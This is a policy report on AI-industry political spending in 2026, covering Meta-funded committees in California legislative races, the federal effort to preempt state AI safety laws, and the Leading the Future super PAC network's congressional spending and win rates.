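The budget was much larger than the spending outsiders could trace by the summer. In August 2026, Jenkins cited a count by the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group that criticizes large technology companies, of more than $20 million in AI money in state races. The money came mostly from Meta and Google and went mainly to Alabama, California, Florida, Georgia, Illinois, Ohio, South Dakota and Texas. In its newsletter *Countdown in Sacramento, Big Tech's Super PAC Surge*, the group accuses Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, of using company money to pursue his own politics.

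### The 2026 races in California

Outside groups and other independent spenders had spent more than $128 million on California's legislative races by late October 2026, compared with nearly $100 million in 2024 and $74.2 million in 2022. Technology interests supplied at least 20% of the contributions to those groups, according to *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* (Johnson and Kimelman, 2026).

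Not all of this was AI money. California Leads spent $17 million, but another committee, Grow California, spent $24 million (Wolffe, 2026, *Voters rebuked Elon Musk, but not California billionaires' spending in down-ballot races*). Grow California's main donors are the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen and the venture capitalist Tim Draper. Both committees usually supported moderate Democrats against more left-wing candidates, many of whom had union support.

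The most expensive example was in Assembly District 67, which covers parts of Los Angeles and Orange counties. Under California's rules, the two candidates with the most primary votes advance to November, whatever their party. Ada Briceño, a labor leader, had the state Democratic Party's endorsement, and her campaign's polls put her well ahead of Mark Pulido, a Democratic city council member. Special interest groups then spent $9.2 million in under two months attacking her and promoting him. Most of the money came from Airbnb, Meta, Google and Larsen. Pulido advanced and Briceño did not.

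Estimates of Meta and Google's share vary. Greene reported that Pulido received almost $250,000 in support from California Leads. *The Astroturf Network Goes Statewide* (Firstenberg, 2026), written for the Phoenix Project, a group that opposes the influence of technology money, puts the figure above $1.25 million. It describes the support as donations, but given California's contribution limits, sums of that size must have been almost entirely independent spending.

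The advertisements rarely mentioned AI. Pulido's supporters promoted him on education, housing and public safety, with testimonials from working people. California Leads' advertisements for Andrae Gonzales, a Bakersfield council member, featured a union electrician. Firstenberg says the two committees deliberately avoided the subject of technology. The pattern extended beyond California. The Tech Oversight Project had collected over 175 advertisements from AI super PACs by August, for federal and state candidates, and most did not discuss AI, according to Jenkins.

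In the June primaries, 11 of the two committees' 12 legislative candidates advanced, by Firstenberg's count. In November, at least nine Democrats with business support won seats, according to Wolffe. Several Republicans backed by California Leads lost, according to *Silicon Valley PACs' $50M Investment in Legislative Moderates Paid Off* (Holtzclaw, 2026), San Jose Inside's version of Wolffe's story. A Fresno reprint, *Big Tech spending reshapes California Legislature in 2026 election* (Wolffe, 2026), names another winner helped by a Meta-funded committee, city council member Annalisa Perea.

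| Candidate with technology money | Seat | Reported support | November result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark Pulido, Democrat | Assembly, Los Angeles and Orange counties | Most of $9.2 million, from Airbnb, Meta, Google and Larsen | Won |
| Scott Sakakihara, Democrat | Senate, Silicon Valley | $3.41 million from technology committees and investors | Won |
| Annalisa Perea, Democrat | Assembly, Fresno | Meta-funded committee | Won |
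| Tony Strickland, Republican | Senate, incumbent | California Leads | Lost |
| Greg Wallis, Republican | Assembly, incumbent | California Leads | Lost |
| Ed Musgrove, Republican | Senate, San Diego | California Leads | Lost |
| Jackie Elward's Democratic opponent | Assembly, north of San Francisco | Nearly $4 million from a super PAC that two billionaires financed | Lost |

The committees' winning record exaggerates the influence of their money. Analysts cited in KQED's *Across California, Big Tech Spending Led to Election Wins* (2026) said the committees did best by backing Democrats in safely Democratic districts. A Democrat who faces a Republican in such a district in November is almost certain to win. The committees also chose local politicians whom voters already knew.

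Spending was most likely to change the outcome in primaries between Democrats. Briceño blames it for her defeat, and the reversal of her lead in the polls makes that plausible, though a campaign's internal polls are weak evidence. In another Assembly primary, Jessie Lopez, a Santa Ana council member, lost by fewer than 1,000 votes after Grow California spent over $1.1 million on advertisements against her. Even a modest effect could have decided that race, but Grow California is Larsen and Draper's committee, not Meta's.

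Money was less useful in more prominent races. Matt Mahan, the mayor of San Jose, received millions from technology executives in his campaign for governor but won only about 4% of the primary vote. Voters hear about candidates for governor from many sources, whereas a few million dollars can pay for much of what they hear about an Assembly candidate. Even so, Elward, a union-backed city council member, won her Assembly race after making billionaires' spending against her a campaign issue.

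### How far Meta's money fits the three marks

The timing is partly consistent with Meta responding to safety advocates. When Meta announced its first committee in August 2025, California's Senate had passed an early version of SB 53, the Assembly was considering a stronger one, and New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act. But California legislators were also considering bills on children's use of chatbots, and less than two weeks before the announcement, Reuters had reported that Meta's internal guidelines allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Meta had at least as much reason to worry about child safety bills as about SB 53, a law it later praised.

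Meta's choice of targets suggests that its main opponents were not safety advocates. Wiener was running for Congress in 2026, not for the legislature. Briceño and Lopez both called for AI regulation, according to Firstenberg, but they were also labor organizers, and California Leads has been open about wanting to counter the unions. *California's legislative races put tech-backed Democrats and Republican gains to the test* (Wolffe, 2026) reports that Grow California shares that aim. The unions spent millions of dollars in response. It is fair to call this contest counter-mobilization, but frontier AI was at most a small part of it.

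Because the advertisements avoided the subject of AI, Meta's statements to reporters are the best evidence of its message. It complained about AI regulation in general, which includes safety rules and much else. Johnson and Kimelman report that technology companies spent heavily on state lobbying in 2025 to soften AI rules and shape about half a dozen data center bills. A legislator who generally distrusts regulation would help Meta on all of these issues.

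Meta is therefore spending in the states to fight technology regulation, of which AI safety laws are only a part. Counting the full $65 million as money against safety advocates would overstate their importance to Meta, and no public record shows what share was directed at them.

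## The campaign to have federal law override state AI laws

Meta's committees have to win over state legislatures one at a time, but a single act of Congress could stop every state from enforcing its AI laws. Since May 2025, the industry and its allies in Washington have sought preemption through the budget bill, the annual defense bill, an executive order and several separate bills. As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed preemption, and state AI laws remained in force.

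### What preemption would do to a law like SB 53

If Congress preempted California's SB 53, the law would not be repealed, but the state could no longer make developers publish their safety plans or penalize them for breaking those plans. The effect on safety would depend on what Congress put in its place.

The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank, explains that a moratorium pauses state authority for a limited time without requiring a federal standard, while ordinary preemption replaces state law with federal law. During a ten-year moratorium, a developer could take its safety plan off its website without breaking any law. If Congress instead preempted state law with a federal safety standard, the developer would have to answer to a federal agency rather than California.

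A federal standard can be a ceiling, which bars states from demanding more than Congress does, or a floor, which lets them go further. The Clean Air Act sets a floor. If Congress set a floor for frontier AI, California could keep enforcing any part of SB 53 that was stricter than the federal rule.

Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* argues that Congress has almost never overridden state laws without a federal rule to fill the gap. Congress did so at least once, in 1998, when it stopped states from introducing new taxes on internet access and put no federal tax in their place. But that law covered a narrow group of taxes, while the 2025 moratorium would have covered most laws written specifically for AI.

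### The argument about a patchwork of state laws

A developer offers the same model in every state and can't easily train a separate version for Colorado, so the strictest state may end up setting the rules for people who have no vote there. Small companies have fewer lawyers to keep track of the differences between state laws. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* counted nearly 100 state AI laws in mid-2025 and nearly 1,000 more proposals. Fred Humphries, a Microsoft vice president, warned of "50 conflicting approaches to AI safety and security", according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* (2025).

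The word "conflicting" is hard to justify. Obsolete's writer asked supporters of the moratorium for examples of state AI laws that required companies to do incompatible things. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a libertarian group with technology donors, pointed to 57 different definitions of AI in state legislation but gave no example of a contradiction. Varying definitions still cost companies money, because they have to work out which ones cover their products. Frontier safety laws vary much less between states. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes the transparency rules in California, New York and Illinois as substantially identical.

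Opponents of the moratorium also replied that Congress was offering no rules of its own. In a letter quoted by StateScoop, state attorneys general complained that the bill lacked "any regulatory scheme to replace or supplement" state laws. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who later supported the moratorium, had said in February 2025, "We can't preempt something with nothing". Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, told Obsolete that companies had also warned of a patchwork when California passed its privacy law in 2018, and that six years later Congress had not passed a national one.

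The patchwork of state AI laws is a good reason to want a federal standard, but it does little to justify banning those laws without one to replace them.

### The ten-year moratorium of 2025

Adam Thierer, an analyst at the free-market R Street Institute, proposed a "learning period moratorium" in May 2024, while California was considering SB 1047. In 2025, OpenAI, Meta, Google and Andreessen Horowitz all asked the Trump administration to override state AI laws in some form. The trade group TechNet suggested a moratorium on state laws about frontier AI until national standards existed. TechNet's members include Anthropic, which did not mention preemption in its own submission. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later called the ten-year ban "far too blunt an instrument".

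House Republicans put the ban into President Trump's tax and spending bill, which passed the House by one vote in May 2025. The bill needed only a simple majority in the Senate instead of the usual 60 votes, but Senate rules restricted it to budget matters. Senator Ted Cruz therefore turned the ban into a condition on federal money. A state that accepted part of a new $500 million broadband fund would have to stop enforcing its AI laws or risk losing its share of an existing $42.5 billion program.

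Accounts differ on who drove the effort. An industry lobbyist told Obsolete that the provision was a "fluke" that came from Andreessen Horowitz, and that larger companies wanted the same thing but feared looking greedy. A consultant to groups opposing the moratorium called it a coordinated effort by technology companies. The larger companies mostly left the public argument to trade groups such as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. American Edge, a nonprofit that Meta has backed with tens of millions of dollars, said it was spending at least $1 million on ads for the moratorium. According to Issue One, eight technology companies spent $36 million on federal lobbying on all subjects in the first half of 2025.

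The opposition was unusually broad. It included 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general and think tanks as politically far apart as the Heritage Foundation and the Center for American Progress, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. The conservative activist Mike Davis urged viewers of Steve Bannon's right-wing podcast to call their senators about an "AI amnesty" for "trillion-dollar Big Tech monopolists", according to an Associated Press story on Cheddar. Davis also advised Trump by text to stay neutral despite pressure from Cruz, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the White House AI adviser, David Sacks.

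Safety advocates were a small part of this coalition. The Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, lobbied against the moratorium, but most opponents were defending laws on deepfakes, discrimination or children's safety, or the right of states to make laws at all.

The broadband condition made the moratorium harder for Republicans to defend because it threatened Montana, a rural Republican state, far more than New York, which was about to pass a frontier AI law. Montana's expected share of the broadband program equaled 22% of its state budget, compared with 0.3% for New York.

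Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, decided the matter. Her state had a law protecting musicians from AI imitation. She and Cruz agreed on a five-year version that would exempt laws on artists' voices and children's safety if they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Critics doubted that the exemptions would work. On June 30, a coalition of over 130 organizations (2025), including children's safety groups, wrote to Senate leaders expressing "deep concerns" about the new version.

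Blackburn then withdrew from the deal. She said Congress could not block the states until it had passed laws on children's online safety and privacy, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Early on July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, adopting an amendment by Blackburn and Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted against it.

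That margin exaggerates the opposition, since even Cruz voted to remove his own provision. Democrats were united, so four Republican votes were enough to defeat it. At least four Republican senators had told Bloomberg Government a week earlier that they had reservations. Once Blackburn left the deal, the remaining supporters had little reason to cast an unpopular vote for a provision that was going to lose.

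### The defense bill and the executive order

In November 2025, supporters of preemption tried to attach it to the annual defense bill. Trump now backed them publicly, declaring that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (Washington Legal Foundation [WLF], 2026). That month, Build American AI announced a $10 million advertising campaign for a national AI framework. The group is the 501(c)(4) advocacy arm of Leading the Future, a super PAC funded by AI investors and executives.

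State officials resisted again, with a bipartisan group of 36 attorneys general urging Congress to reject the proposal, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban* (2025). In early December, Republican leaders left preemption out of the defense bill, most likely because this bill, unlike the budget bill, needed Democratic votes to reach 60 in the Senate. Nearly every Republican senator had also voted against a similar ban five months earlier.

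On December 11, 2025, Trump acted without Congress and signed an executive order directing the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, a condition similar to the one the Senate had just rejected.

Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), responded that a president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Butler is right that an executive order cannot repeal a state law. The administration still has to persuade a court that the law is invalid or persuade Congress to override it. But the order did not need a vote in Congress, and the threat of a lawsuit or lost funding can affect a state legislature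 long before a judge rules.

The White House also put direct pressure on Republicans in the states, including Utah and Florida, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026). In Utah, it opposed a bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative and former Google employee, that would have required frontier developers to publish safety and child protection plans. In February 2026, the White House sent Utah legislators a memo that called the bill "unfixable", and the legislature adjourned in March without passing it. Many bills fail in Utah's short session, so the memo may not have been decisive, but it was unusual for a Republican administration to rebuke a legislator of its own party.

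Legislators in other states were less easily deterred. In Illinois, they passed a frontier safety bill almost unanimously, with Republican support. Its sponsor, the Democratic state senator Mary Edly-Allen, said in a story carried by Fortune (2026), "I don't know if you've met Illinois, but we're pretty independent." Republican-led and Democratic-led states also passed chatbot laws in 2026.

### Lawsuits and the Federal Trade Commission

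Colorado was the first major legal target. Its 2024 AI Act dealt mainly with discrimination in areas such as housing and hiring, not catastrophic risk. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the law. Before any court ruled, Colorado replaced it with a milder law based on notifying people about the use of AI. Governor Jared Polis signed the new law on May 14, 2026. EPIC complained that it removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

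The lawsuits may have helped the industry get a weaker law without winning in court. But companies were fighting the original act well before Trump's order, and Colorado had already postponed it, so the state might have rewritten it anyway.

In July, the Federal Trade Commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement in which it argues that federal law already overrides state laws like Colorado's original act wherever the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law. Even a final version would be only the agency's reading of the law, which courts could reject.

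### From the White House framework to the FRONTIER Act

On March 20, 2026, the White House sent Congress a framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Technology companies and venture capitalists praised it, while state lawmakers with AI laws to protect criticized it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026).

Blackburn, who had helped defeat the moratorium, then negotiated with the White House. She would accept some preemption of state law if the White House supported the Kids Online Safety Act, age verification and a law against AI imitations of people. By late June, White House officials disagreed about how much state law to override, and children's safety groups were uncomfortable with overriding any, according to Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026). Trump met Blackburn and Cruz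 on July 20 but did not give her package a final endorsement, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

Obernolte instead looked for a Democratic partner. On June 4, he and Lori Trahan of Massachusetts released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have required frontier developers to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and submit to outside audits. In return, it would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. Trahan wrote that she was motivated by the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company had announced in April.

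Bullock, who researches catastrophic risk at the Institute for Law & AI, thought the draft's safety rules were the best proposed in Congress so far. He argues that state laws are weaker than they look. xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a cursory plan, and California has no realistic way to demand a better one. In Illinois, companies will choose and pay their own auditors, which rewards auditors for being lenient. A federal agency could license auditors and set minimum standards for the plans.

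Bullock still opposed the draft because of its preemption clause. Courts tend to consider what a state law does as well as how it is worded, so the clause might have overridden some children's chatbot laws that companies could obey only by changing how they train their models. It would also have blocked stricter safety laws that states might pass from 2027 to 2029. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project criticized the bill more harshly, saying it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling".

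Seven weeks later, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a developer that broke its own safety plan could owe up to $1 million per violation per day, while SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. The Commerce Department could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reports. Despite the word "new," Trahan's office says the clause targets existing laws, namely SB 53 and the New York and Illinois safety laws.

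| Proposal | State laws it would override | Federal safety rules in exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium, 2025 | Most laws written specifically for AI | None |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft | Laws "specifically regulating" AI development, for three years | Safety plans, incident reports and audits |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | State rules for developers on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports | Safety plans, incident reports, audits and emergency orders |
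| Trahan's November 2026 proposal | State rules less protective than the federal bill | The FRONTIER Act's rules as a minimum |

Several safety groups welcomed the change. Nathan Calvin, the top lawyer at Encode AI, called the new bill "meaningfully better" than the draft, and Bullock called it the best AI safety bill in any jurisdiction, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying*. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which works on auditing, still wanted Congress to keep state laws in force until the federal replacements were ready. Otherwise, a developer could go months without being subject to either.

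By September, the bill had three sponsors from each party (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). But it has not become law, and the House has been slow to act on AI generally. By mid-September, House committees had approved 11 AI bills, none of which had reached the floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

The November elections strengthened the opponents of broad preemption. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026). On November 19, Trahan proposed making the FRONTIER Act a floor, so that states could keep more protective laws. A floor might satisfy many Democrats, but it would give up much of what preemption's supporters want, because California could still set stricter rules for the whole industry. Any bill would also need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

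### Money against a broad coalition

Supporters of preemption appear to have had more money than its opponents, but they lost twice in Congress in 2025. These defeats are weak evidence of what a long, expensive campaign could achieve. American Edge's seven-figure campaign was modest for a national issue, and Build American AI announced its $10 million campaign only weeks before the attempt to put preemption in the defense bill failed.

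The opponents' main advantage was that their allies already held office and had local authority that would be hard for an industry to buy in a few weeks. Governors and attorneys general did not need advertising to get senators' attention, and they could explain which of their states' laws would be overridden. A senator who ignored them risked a fight with officials of the same party at home.

The industry's allies had more success when fewer people had to agree. Trump could sign the executive order alone, and the White House could easily send Utah a memo. Access to the president therefore seems to have been more useful than advertising, although companies may have gained some of that access through earlier donations and lobbying.

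The failed moratorium may have lost the industry some allies. The consultant who spoke to Obsolete argued that tying the moratorium to Trump's bill made it harder for national Democrats to oppose state AI rules, as Nancy Pelosi had done with SB 1047. The argument is plausible, but the consultant was working against the moratorium.

Safety advocates should be cautious about treating the 99 to 1 vote as a sign of their own strength. Musicians, parents' groups and Republican governors all opposed the moratorium because it threatened laws they cared about. The FRONTIER Act explicitly protects state laws on minors and mainly preempts those on frontier safety, so most of those allies would have less reason to fight it. If Congress kept that narrow preemption but weakened the federal safety rules, safety advocates might have to oppose the bill largely on their own.

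## Leading the Future, from its launch to the November 2026 elections

Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that AI investors and executives started in August 2025, tries to influence who gets elected to Congress. Meta's committees, by contrast, work in state politics, and the preemption campaign depended on people who already held office in Washington. Leading the Future spent $37.6 million on congressional races in the 2026 elections, and the candidate it spent the most to support lost.

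### The crypto industry's example

The founders modeled the network on Fairshake, a group of super PACs that the cryptocurrency industry finances. Fairshake spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes Fairshake's approach as building a huge fund, using it to punish candidates who want strict rules, and supporting friendly or persuadable candidates in both parties.

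Two races made Fairshake's reputation. It spent $10 million against Katie Porter, a Democrat who lost a Senate primary in California, and it helped defeat Senator Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat and crypto skeptic (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz*). Fairshake took credit for Brown's defeat almost immediately and later claimed a win rate of 91%, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026).

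Brown was a Democrat in a state that Trump carried easily that year, so he might have lost anyway. But a member of Congress deciding how to vote on a crypto bill could not be sure of that, which meant Fairshake could influence politicians it never attacked.

Adam Kovacevich runs Chamber of Progress, the trade group that opposed SB 1047. He thinks the AI super PACs are following this playbook. In News Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026), a reprint of a Los Angeles Times article, he says the crypto industry realized "there's no substitute for building up political power".

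### Donors and committees

The founders launched Leading the Future with a promised budget of about $100 million. The largest backers were Andreessen Horowitz, which had also been a main donor to Fairshake, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, with his wife, Anna. Smaller supporters included the investor Ron Conway, the AI company Perplexity and Joe Lonsdale, a cofounder of the data company Palantir. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, reportedly helped conceive the network. Brockman has said he gave in a personal capacity, and OpenAI says no outside political group represents its views.

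The network's two leaders come from opposite parties. Josh Vlasto, also a spokesman for Fairshake, used to work for the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer, and Zac Moffatt worked on a campaign for the Republican Mitt Romney. The network also has a separate super PAC for each party. The totals below come from Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of a tracker that White runs. The figures for money raised evidently exclude transfers within the network.

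| Group | Role | Raised | Spent on races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Collects most donations and funds the other committees | $75.1 million | Little or nothing directly |
| Think Big | Democratic races | $5.5 million | $18.7 million |
| American Mission | Republican candidates | $250,000 | $16.3 million |
| Building the Future | Candidates who favor data centers, from October 2026 | None reported | $2.5 million |
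| Build American AI | 501(c)(4) group that runs issue campaigns | Not public | Not public |

Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and the Brockmans gave $75 million, about 93% of everything the super PACs reported raising. Andreessen and Horowitz, who founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, and the Brockmans gave $25 million between them.

The network says it wants Congress to set one national framework for AI. At the launch, it promised to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or help China overtake the United States. In April 2026, Vlasto and Moffatt said they would support candidates committed to a framework that creates jobs and "protects the safety of users, families, and communities", according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Vlasto told CNBC that getting the rules right was urgent because the technology was at an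 early stage but spreading quickly. Critics such as White reply that a single framework is meant to override stricter state rules.

Donors to the super PACs are public, but it is harder to find out whom the super PACs paid. On May 5, 2026, the Campaign Legal Center filed a complaint with the FEC against Think Big and American Mission. According to the center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending*, Think Big had paid 96.8% of its disbursements, over $6.4 million, to one company, Lantern Production Consultants, and American Mission had paid 94.4%, over $4.1 million, to another, Summit Ridge Media Group.

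Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) reports that both companies were registered in Delaware on the same day, a few weeks before the super PACs began to advertise on a large scale, and that both gave mail centers as their addresses. The center argues that new companies with no public presence could not have supplied so many services themselves. It believes they passed the work to established consultants, whom the law requires the super PACs to name. Those consultants may have wanted to avoid publicity or upsetting their own party by working for a network that supports both parties.

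The complaint is only an allegation. The practice continued, and by late October the network had sent more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's findings. Leading the Future did not respond to Sledge's request for comment.

### Why the announced total is larger than the filed one

Federal filings for the Leading the Future network add up to $80.8 million for the whole election cycle, or about $75 million for the lead super PAC alone. News stories often give the network's total as $125 million or more. Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) uses the same figure. In April 2026, the network announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million.

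Part of the difference may be money that donors promised and never gave. Leading the Future had said the Brockmans would give $50 million in total, but the second half, due in early 2026, never came. If the $125 million included that pledge, the missing $25 million accounts for more than half of the $44 million gap.

The rest may have gone to groups that do not report their donors to the FEC, such as Build American AI and state political committees. The network has at least one state committee, American Mission Florida, and KERA News (2026) reports that it also funded a PAC for Byron Donalds, a Republican candidate for governor of Florida. The federal total already includes the $3 million that Leading the Future gave American Mission Florida in early 2026, but donors can also give to a state committee directly.

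News Times breaks down the money differently. It counts $25 million from the Brockmans and $100 million tied to a large venture capital firm, apparently Andreessen Horowitz, which add up to $125 million without the Brockmans' second gift. The federal filings show only $50 million from the firm's founders, so if this breakdown is correct, the missing money is the firm's and either went to the nonprofit or had not yet been paid. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. The $81 million is the safer figure for what the network could spend on federal elections.

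The super PACs raised $80.8 million, spent $37.6 million on races and had just over $20 million left after the elections. The remaining $23 million or so must have gone to other things, probably including staff, research and the state committees.

### Primaries in Texas, North Carolina and Illinois

The network spent most of its money on primaries because of races like those in Texas. Retirements and a new district map had left several seats there without an incumbent, and the primary would effectively decide the winner in safe Republican districts.

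American Mission spent about $747,000 supporting Chris Gober, a lawyer who had worked for Elon Musk's super PAC. The Texas Tribune reported that this was nearly half of all advertising spending on Gober's behalf. By mid-March, the committee had spent more than three-quarters of the money that AI-linked PACs had put into congressional races in the state.

| Candidate | District | Reported support from the network | Primary result |
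|---|---|---|---|
| Chris Gober, Republican | Texas 10th | $747,000 | Won |
| Jessica Steinmann, Republican | Texas 8th | $511,000 | Won |
| Tom Sell, Republican | Texas 19th | $579,000 | Led with 40%, then won a runoff |
| Jace Yarbrough, Republican | Texas 32nd | Almost $130,000 | Won after the runner-up withdrew |
| Melissa Bean, Democrat | Illinois 8th | $1.1 million | Won |
| Jesse Jackson Jr., Democrat | Illinois 2nd | $1.4 million | Lost |

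These victories do not prove that the spending helped. American Mission began advertising in Sell's race only after the first round, in which he won more than twice as many votes as any opponent. In a Montana primary, an OpenAI-linked super PAC spent $877,000 supporting a Republican who won by 30 points, a margin too large for that sum to explain. The loser, Al Olszewski, still told the Los Angeles Times that a grassroots candidate could not compete with such money.

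A super PAC tied to Public First, the Anthropic-supported network that opposes Leading the Future, spent roughly $1.6 million supporting Representative Valerie Foushee in the Democratic primary in North Carolina's 4th District, according to a tracker by the newsletter Transformer. Foushee won. Counting every race won with "AI money" as a victory for Leading the Future would wrongly include races like this one, where its opponents backed the winner.

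The network suffered its first clear defeat in Illinois. Think Big spent $1.4 million supporting Jesse Jackson Jr., a former congressman who had pleaded guilty in a fraud case in 2013, and a Public First committee spent about $1 million against him. Donna Miller, a county commissioner, won. Jackson's conviction gave his opponents an obvious subject for attack ads, so the result is weak evidence of how voters felt about AI.

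Fairshake did worse in Illinois. It spent more than $10 million against Lieutenant Governor Juliana Stratton, who still won the Democratic nomination for the Senate, according to *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois’s Democratic primaries* (Brown, 2026).

### Advertisements about other subjects

Voters who saw these ads would rarely have guessed who paid for them. American Mission promoted Gober as a "Trump conservative" and "MAGA warrior" and mentioned technology only as a way to defeat China. In the Illinois Democratic primaries, AI and crypto groups funded by the same few donors ran ads that mostly promised to fight the Trump administration.

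The obvious reason is that AI is unpopular. Most voters polled are wary of it and do not want data centers near their homes. Public First's committees mostly avoided the subject too.

The results are hard to interpret because the ads did not mention AI. A voter who chose Gober for supporting Trump expressed no opinion on preemption. But candidates know who paid for the ads. Ian Vandewalker, who studies political money at the Brennan Center for Justice, told The Texas Tribune that legislators would probably listen to the industry and might be "afraid of making them angry". Brian Roberts, a political scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, saw less influence, since the PACs mostly chose candidates who already agreed with them. He added that new members have little say over which bills Congress takes up.

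### One target

Fairshake's method depends on attacking some opponents so that others become cautious. Leading the Future attacked only one candidate, Alex Bores, the Democratic sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, who lost his primary in June. It spent $8.2 million against him, 22% of its total.

The network had promised more when it announced its campaign against Bores in November 2025, saying it would "aggressively oppose policymakers and candidates in states across the country" who obstructed American leadership in AI. An analyst quoted in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) thought the main purpose was "sending a message to other candidates", because a single new member of Congress would have little effect on AI policy.

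That message weakened when no second attack followed. Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor* cited a person who knew the network's strategy and said after the primary that it was unlikely to mount another negative campaign on that scale. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which supports stricter rules, told Politico that politicians no longer seemed particularly afraid of the network. Kovacevich dismissed such talk from the losing side as spin. He is right that the network got the result it paid for in that race, but its spending deters other politicians only if they expect the same treatment, and by the summer they had less reason to expect it.

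### The November elections

The network was cautious in the general election. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent about $10 million on it, mostly in safe seats. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of direct spending by AI super PACs on both sides had gone to contested general election races.

The main exception was the Senate race in South Carolina, where American Mission and Building the Future supported the Republican, Darline Graham. Estimates of their spending grew as new filings came in. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) put it at $4.5 million, over three times what pro-AI groups had spent supporting anyone else. Stan put it at $4.8 million, and Citation Needed at $5.2 million.

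Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Rouhandeh had described the spending as a sign that the industry was desperate to keep its allies, not as a reward for an outstanding champion. South Carolina had long elected only Republicans to the Senate, so the network may have expected to protect a fairly safe seat and found itself in a close race.

The share of spending that went to competitive races depends a good deal on whether South Carolina's counts as one. The $5.2 million for Graham was about 14% of the network's spending on congressional races, so Sledge's 5% probably excludes South Carolina. Even with Graham included, Leading the Future put little money into the contests that decided which party would control Congress.

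Democrats won control, and voters sided against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Stan cites a Fortune tally in which most of the Republicans whom either AI network supported in close races lost. Republicans generally did badly that year, so these defeats are weak evidence of a backlash against AI money in particular. They do show the risk the network took by spending half of its money on Republicans. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, partly credits opposition to data centers for the Democratic victories.

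### Why a high win rate says little

By midsummer, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had supported had won their primaries, two were still waiting for theirs, and only Jackson had lost, by CNBC's count. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman, said the network's resources would let it keep "building a deep bench of pro-innovation champions", according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

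White's work on Fairshake shows why such a number can mislead. After the 2026 elections, a Fairshake spokesman claimed victory in 86 of 93 races, about 92%. White separated the races where Fairshake's candidate was a clear or likely favorite from the competitive ones. Her totals differ from the spokesman's by one race and two wins.

| Type of race | Races | Won | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairshake's candidate was the favorite | 74 | 74 | 100% |
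| Competitive | 18 | 10 | 56% |
| All | 92 | 84 | 91% |

Even if Fairshake's money had no effect, its candidates would have won the 74 races in which they were favorites. If the other 18 were even contests, they would also have won about nine of those, for a total of 83 wins out of 92, or 90%. They actually won 84. Deciding the 18 competitive races by coin toss would produce at least 84 wins overall about 41% of the time.

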